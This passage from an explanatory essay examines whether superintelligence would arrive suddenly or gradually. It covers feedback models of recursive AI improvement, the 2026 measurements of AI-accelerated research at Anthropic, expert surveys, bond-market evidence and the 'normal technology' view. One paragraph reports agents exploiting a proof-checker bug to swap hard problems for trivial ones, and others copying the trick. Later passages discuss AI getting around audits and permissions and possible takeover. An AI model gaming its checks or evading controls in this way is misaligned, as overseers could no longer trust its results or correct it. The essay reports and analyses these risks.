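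The form of payment would also affect people's political power. If a legislature set the dividend each year, people would depend on a government that might no longer need their work or their taxes. Shares in their own names would be harder to take away and could carry votes in the companies that owned the machines. But people can sell shares, and those who needed cash would probably sell first, so the designers of a universal basic capital scheme would have to decide whether to allow sales.

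## Would superintelligence come as one break or as a series of changes?

Some researchers expect one sudden jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, while others expect several smaller jumps or a steady climb. If AI kept improving quickly after it reached human level, governments might not have the years they would need to design a universal capital scheme, pass the laws and buy the shares.

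### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a single jump in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

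Good's definition and his remark about design are hard to dispute, but his next step is weaker. He compares the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people with powerful tools build today's AI systems. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be worse at designing AI than the company that built it. If it did outdo the company, it could design something better than itself, but Good doesn't show how much better, or how long the work would take. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, all the later gains would total no more than the first.

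In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, that an increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether it does depends on how research works, and a simple model makes the question more precise.

### When feedback speeds progress up

Recursive improvement means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Better AI can do more research each month, but researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

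Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its capability doubles the amount of research it does in a month. Suppose also that each doubling requires *h* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *h* ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If *h* is less than 2, the AI's research speed grows faster than the amount of research needed, so progress accelerates. If *h* is more than 2, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the research.

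If *h* is 1.4, each doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.4 months and the third 5.9, and any number of doublings would fit within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If *h* is 2.4 and the first doubling again takes 12 months, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than five years.

| Doublings completed | Capability compared with the start | Months if each takes 70% as long | Months if each takes equally long | Months if each takes 120% as long |
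|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 39 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 | 240 | 2,240 |

Mathematicians call growth hyperbolic when it reaches infinity on a finite date. In the 70 per cent case, as in the growth models that reach infinite output, some other limit would have to slow growth before month 40, and the curve would bend into an S shape. The model doesn't show whether that would happen after three doublings or after twenty.

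The time needed for experiments could limit this acceleration. Suppose two of the 12 months needed for the first doubling are spent waiting for results that greater intelligence cannot speed up, and only the other ten months shrink by 30 per cent with each doubling. Ten doublings would then take 52 months instead of 39, and the time for each one would approach two months. Capability would still grow extremely fast, but it would remain finite at every date.

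Nobody knows *h* for AI research, but computer chips offer a rough comparison. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the period they studied, so each doubling took roughly 16 per cent more research than the last. That makes *h* about 1.16, well below 2. If chips had been able to do their own research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, each doubling would have taken only 58 per cent as long as the one before. Both conditions are unrealistic, and chipmakers also need factories. But the figure shows that research can get steadily harder without ruling out an explosion.

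### How far superintelligence is from AGI

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. On virtually any task, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. It would also have to be perhaps ten times faster. The report specifies 2010 technology because experts with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

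A system as good as a human expert at everything would be well above the first of these two levels and well below the second. A single result such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet the higher bar, which covers nearly all human activity. Nobody could run the full test, since it would occupy tens of thousands of experts for a decade. Genewein and colleagues accept that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they had one, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar point, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He compares the change to falling into a black hole, where someone can cross the point of no return without noticing.

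Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would stop near human level, because it has advantages that grow with computing power. AI can take in several books in seconds and have a far larger working memory than a person. More computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. An AI system can move to better hardware, and its owner can copy it with everything it has learned. Copies can share their experience directly, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

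Brains may keep an advantage in energy use. Genewein and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such models and so may never form them.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

Developers could get from AGI to superintelligence by continuing to scale up computing power, models and data, or by finding fundamentally new methods, which are almost impossible to forecast. They could also organise many human-level agents into companies or markets that, like human institutions, achieve more than any member could alone. This could produce superintelligence even if no single agent became much cleverer than a person. The agents would have to be able to coordinate, though, and Imas and his co-authors found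 that most benchmarks ignore this ability.

The fourth route is recursive improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three mechanisms by analogy with human evolution. The genetic kind improves the system's own design, including its code and chips. The cultural kind produces data, tools and proofs that later systems can learn from. AlphaZero, for instance, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. The cooperative kind comes from specialisation, which frees resources that a group can use to grow and specialise further. (Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm his own food.)

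People can pursue all four routes at once, and success on one helps with the others. Several things could slow them down.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good text, perhaps this decade | Simulations, practice and data written by AI |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing as fast | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
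| Method | Large neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each discovery takes more effort than the last | Very large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI cannot form concepts that people have not already formed | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can score superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI that writes tests and monitors other AI |
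| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead governments to impose limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor problem. The chip industry took four decades to expand its research 18-fold. They estimate that the effective supply of computing power grows about tenfold a year, so a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. They admit this is slightly generous, because part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending. Without that part, the supply grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take almost two years. Extra researchers would help less wherever they had to share a limited number of machines for experiments.

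The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's systems, but only on science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI cannot invent concepts from text alone, it will have to get them from observation and experiment, and the time those take will limit progress. But no human reader of the 1650s could have worked out general relativity from books either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and argument, and AI systems with laboratories might need less time.

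A system that improves itself needs some measure of improvement, and it may learn to exploit that measure. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents proved increasingly difficult theorems for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents then denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. If the developers had been using those scores to train the next generation, they would have rewarded cheating. The speed of recursive improvement is therefore limited by how fast people or trustworthy machines can check the results. Catalini and colleagues expect the same bottleneck in the wider economy.

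### Two challenges to a single threshold

The estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year combines three trends. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms need only a third as much computing for the same result. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. If all three trends lasted another decade, effective computing power would grow ten billion times. People could then run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are human beings.

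Investment cannot grow at that rate for long, so Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen without that growth. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a given task to a quarter or less each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could then afford work on the scale of the most expensive AI projects of 2026, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with the machines that made cloth and tools cheap and standard. It requires no further breakthrough, so society could change enormously without any system reaching AGI.

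The trend may not hold for ten years. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster than fourfold a year since 2023, but partly because of competition between suppliers, which may not continue. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate, though. If costs only halved each year, the billion-dollar job would still cost about $1 million after a decade. The gaps in today's systems are a more serious problem, because cheap copies would have the same gaps. As in the weak-link models of growth, output would then depend on the tasks the copies still could not do. Some users would also need the newest model whatever it cost, for example to defend a network against attackers who had it.

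The other challenge is that if progress continues beyond AGI, AI might bring a series of transformations as it makes breakthroughs in one field after another. Genewein and colleagues say only that they cannot rule this out. The possibility fits the unevenness of current systems. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, calls them "spiky". He considers AI already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still lacking in common sense. If AI passes human level in different fields at different times, there will be no single date when superintelligence arrives.

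A series of changes could still happen quickly. In the 70 per cent case, the fifth doubling takes less than three months. Several transformations could come so close together that governments would have no time to respond to one before the next began, and most people would remember them as a single event.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the idea of a sudden jump since at least 2008, when he debated it with Robin Hanson. One of his main arguments is that a modest improvement in design can have enormous effects. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet only people have built cities or gone to the Moon. He also compares AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one other to split on average, but grows by itself if it causes slightly more than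 one. AI could similarly seem unimpressive as a researcher until a small improvement made the process of AI improving AI self-sustaining.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is moderately good at it, and companies will have strong reasons to use it. The world would therefore already be changing quickly when the more powerful system arrived. He replied to the chimpanzee argument that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas engineers select AI systems for useful abilities at every stage and so should get the gains gradually.

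Christiano defined gradual change as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even that four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth in history. He and Yudkowsky agreed that AI could transform the world quickly, but disagreed about how much warning people would get from the economy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question on which their views predicted different answers, and in 2021 chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16 per cent and Christiano about 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result only slightly favours Yudkowsky, because both men had thought it unlikely and his probability was only about twice Christiano's.

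Technologies have sometimes advanced in sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, identifies ten jumps that each clearly represented more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on some measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the *Great Eastern*, a ship far larger than any before it. The researchers looked specifically for likely jumps, so their sample is weak evidence of how often ordinary technologies make them. Large jumps also don't always matter much. Nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers, but the *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship.

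### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Good's argument was hard to test while AI contributed almost nothing to its own development. That had changed by 2026. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which tasks Claude had led. The higher share also doesn't show that research as a whole sped up, because Claude may have led the tasks that were easiest to hand over.

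In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster overall, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which estimated a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

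In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey with coarse questions. Anthropic then gave METR much more access, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data about computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

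METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace had doubled, AI would account for a rise to about 1.8 times the old pace.

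| Estimate | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of AI research in August | Anthropic | Ratings by its own models |
| Progress 1.7 times as fast | Anthropic | Technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models |
| Progress 1.4 times as fast | METR | Benchmarks, with other developers' models included |
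| Progress about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3) | METR | Overall judgement |
| Staff about 12 times as productive | Anthropic employees | Informal polls and interviews |

The employees' figure may be consistent with the others. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the company would move only twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55 per cent instant, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't simply add up to a faster company.

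There are also good reasons to doubt the doubling. According to Infobae, METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. The lower figure for models from all developers may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. Todd had suggested this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* as one explanation for a jump in the scores of Anthropic's models. His other explanation was an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding counts against the compute explanation but not against catching up.

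Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of what the team found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

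In the feedback model, a real doubling of the pace of research leads to an explosion only if the faster research produces AI that raises the pace again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

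Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed this early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the stronger view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that the threshold "has already been crossed".

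The evidence from other companies is mostly statements by their leaders. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Neither statement gives a speed-up that can be compared with Anthropic's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, calls the acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden jump in capability. It recommends that all the leading laboratories track this acceleration in a standard way, but notes that competition discourages any one company from going first.

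### How forecasters responded

METR's findings changed some forecasts sharply. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. By the end of 2025 the group thought progress was slower than in the scenario and expected superintelligence around 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In November 2026 it moved back towards its original dates. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland as saying he had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

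The feedback model helps explain such large swings. If each doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the last, the explosion comes within 40 months. At 90 per cent it comes within ten years, and at 100 per cent it never comes. One year of noisy benchmark scores from one company is not enough to tell these cases apart reliably. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He doubts that recursive improvement will begin at any single moment, though he thinks there will be a recognisable point after which people are less and less involved.

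Christiano now expects very rapid progress as well. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until they are much better at controlling and securing their systems. Still, research changed much as Christiano had predicted. AI made researchers moderately faster before it could replace them, and companies put it to use at once.

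His prediction about the economy is more likely to be wrong. World output must grow by 19 per cent a year to double in four years, and it has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2028 and affected output quickly, there would not be time for four years of such rapid growth beforehand. AI researchers would have seen the change build over several generations of models, but most other people would have had very little warning from their work or from the growth figures.

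## How widely is the transition accepted as significant, and who disagrees?

Most surveyed experts think general AI is decades away, but many of them expect AI to rank with the great technologies of the past well before then. Experts therefore agree much more widely that AI will matter than they do about when general AI will arrive or whether its effects would amount to a new era.

### How much experts think AI will matter

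Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

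The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, a 24 per cent chance of level 9 and an 11 per cent chance of level 10. Together, these give a 70 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63 per cent in the first survey in 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

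Experts saw about a one-in-three chance that AI's effect would be at least as large as agriculture's, a threshold close to the usual definition of transformative AI. They thought the most likely single outcome was an effect comparable to electricity's. Most would probably accept that AI is one of the most important technologies of the century, but fewer would accept that it will end the Industrial Age by 2040.

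Opinion has moved upwards slowly. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than that and 11 per cent moved down.

Researchers also expect very large effects if machines become better than people at everything. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. These answers show that the field takes the stakes seriously, but they don't indicate how near such machines are.

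### When they expect AGI

The LEAP survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system also had to cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039.

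Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The same experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians, but it suggests many experts think AI could transform society without passing such a demanding test of generality.

The question also asked about panellists' future opinions, not directly about AGI. Such forecasts can be mistaken for probabilities. In an earlier case, a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the institute had presented one result as a probability although it had never asked for one. The institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone could be certain of that share and still think the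 scenario had almost no chance of winning a majority.

Wording made an even larger difference in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation also requiring companies to deploy the machines. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap is better evidence that respondents had no settled view than that machines would need 69 years to go from doing every task to doing every occupation.

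Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier, with central estimates in the 2030s by early 2026. They also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

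In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, so a respondent who expected a new method to succeed next year could have given the same answer, although sceptics often cite the result as a verdict on whether AGI is coming. It is also unclear whether a language model that reasons at length and runs its own programs still counts as a scaled-up "current approach".

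Some of the experts' forecasts already look too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

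Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The panel now looks too cautious about mathematics and software, but it may still be right about the economy, where there has been less time to test its forecasts.

### Economists and the public

The July 2026 statement shows how far concern has spread among economists, but it committed its signatories to little. In a Kent Clark Center poll of leading economists on AI and growth, Karl Whelan of University College Dublin thought the effect was most likely positive but doubted that anyone could know it would be substantial. He asked whether AI was a bigger leap than the internet, which had raised productivity for a few years before the effect apparently faded.

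The public expects AI to have smaller and less beneficial effects than experts do. The public's average on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25, between credit cards and electricity. Some 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and almost 70 per cent of superforecasters. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

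Even these figures may overstate the public's enthusiasm, because many of LEAP's public participants had joined earlier studies and are unusually engaged. The institute does weight their answers to match the population. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults a similar question in August 2024, only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among Pew's AI experts, the figure was 56 per cent, almost the same as LEAP's. People who are pessimistic about AI, such as those who expect it to destroy millions of jobs, may still think it as significant as any engineer does.

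### What bond prices imply

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that anyone who expects transformative AI should expect high real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect AI to kill them. In either case, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings.

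Economists often write the relationship as:

r = ρ + θg

In the equation r = ρ + θg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer to consume now instead of later, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the real rate is 3 per cent. Suppose everyone became certain that growth would jump to 15 per cent after five years. Average growth over ten years would be 8.5 per cent, so the real rate on a ten-year bond would rise to 9.5 per cent.

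Chow and his co-authors found that long-term real rates in early 2023 were far too low for that, and concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within about 30 years. This is good evidence that investors were not confident of such growth, but much weaker evidence that they had ruled it out. If they gave the jump in the example a 10 per cent chance, the ten-year rate would rise only from 3 to about 3.5 per cent, and a change in central bank policy or government borrowing could easily move it by that much.

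A more direct method is to measure how markets react when a company releases a better model. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means investors expected slower growth than before, or thought an extreme outcome, whether extinction or abundance, had become less likely.

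A fall in yields could also come from higher saving. If the gains from AI go mostly to the owners of capital, workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes interest rates down even while total output grows faster. The releases in the study also came before most of the AI agents that led forecasters to change their minds.

Sarma and colleagues regard investment in AI as another useful signal, because investors are making informed bets with their own money. But a company that expected AI to be as important as electricity would build data centres even if it didn't believe in a new era. Investment this large therefore supports level 8 on Silver's scale better than level 9.

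### What governments did in 2026

Governments began using the term "superintelligence" in the autumn of 2026, but agreed to very little. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

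Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. Both governments evidently considered AI important enough to discuss at the highest level. But a government that expected AI to produce only powerful hacking tools would also have reason to take both measures, so they are weak evidence that either country expects a new economic age.

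### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known case against treating superintelligence as imminent, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic and social effects will unfold over decades and that people can remain in control of it throughout. They accept that AI may be transformative, and they also call electricity and the internet "normal". Yascha Mounk reasonably objected, in the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal.

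Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore probably be close to the typical LEAP expert on Silver's scale. They disagree with people who expect the effects within a few years, or who think of AI as something like a separate species.

They divide progress into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products, such as a program that helps engineers write code. Adoption follows when people and organisations use the products and change how they work. Only adoption affects the economy, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed.

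Narayanan describes these limits in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Inventors tend to crowd into the same few ideas. A product has to work reliably, whereas a model can do well on a test despite frequent mistakes. Individuals need time to learn to use the product, organisations then have to change their business models, and governments may have to change laws. Even a model that passes the bar exam may be of limited use to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions.

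Slow adoption also slows innovation. Narayanan argues that developers have already used most of what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing real work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to find rare and dangerous situations on the road. He says in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI can learn to handle such cases without engineers writing a rule for each, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations. A company can't get that experience until a customer trusts its system enough to use it.

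Narayanan's favourite cautionary example is radiology. Ten years after Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any particular skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, it would be risky to predict employment from benchmarks.

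### The electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. A Victorian factory had one steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Owners had to put the machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and kept the whole system turning even when they needed only one lathe.

When electricity arrived in the 1880s, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and switch off the ones they weren't using. But they needed architects and managers who understood the new design, and it rarely made sense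 to abandon a good building before it wore out. Electric motors supplied about half of the power in American factories only around 1920, some forty years after the first power stations.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to answer Robert Solow, who had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David wrote that someone in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, and that industrial productivity growth had slowed sharply in Britain and the United States from 1890 to 1913. The IMF (2025) makes the point more generally, noting that steam required workers to move into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computers required firms to reorganise their administration. The sectors that use a new technology are also too small at first to raise national growth by much.

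Given this precedent, productivity figures for 2026 would look ordinary whether AI were as important as electricity or much less important, since David's argument applies to any technology whose gains are still to come. The delays have also become shorter. Computers raised American productivity growth within about 25 years of the first personal computers, and a third delay could be shorter still.

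### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world around it. Power depends on what people let the system control. An AI that can plan a perfect bank transfer has no power over a bank that hasn't given it access. They argue that people who forecast superintelligence often assume a more capable system will automatically become more powerful, but that institutions can prevent this with audits, monitoring, limited permissions and ways to shut a system down.

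*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) extends the argument to AI that improves itself. It says that many of the limits on an AI system are outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. It also argues that controlling AI without first making its goals match ours "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the future it describes, much human work consists of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does.

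The distinction is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep the limits in place. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make people relax them. A bank that checks every action of its AI may lose customers to one that checks only a sample. Control also depends on whether a very capable system can find ways around the restrictions. Audits and permissions have to withstand attempts their designers did not think of.

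### Why AGI might not be a milestone

If the effects of AI depend on adoption, the day somebody builds AGI should be fairly uneventful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. They also ask why, if AGI is so momentous, its arrival wouldn't be obvious. Nobody had to debate the definition of an atomic bomb after the first test, whereas people were still arguing in December 2026 about whether AGI had arrived.

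AGI did have consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached it. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had done so. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that lawyers created those consequences, and that the need for a panel shows how unclear the concept is.

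But a change can be important even if its boundary is vague. Historians disagree by decades about when the Industrial Revolution began, yet it did begin a new era. The objection is therefore a convincing reason not to celebrate a particular day as the arrival of AGI, but it doesn't give much reason to doubt that an economy with general AI would differ fundamentally from one without it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs to build a single general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services that would each do a limited job and then stop, in place of one agent with its own goals. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, and some of them would develop new services as people needed them. To design a bridge, for example, an engineer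 might use one service to propose structures, another to test them under load and a third to look for mistakes in the work of the first two.

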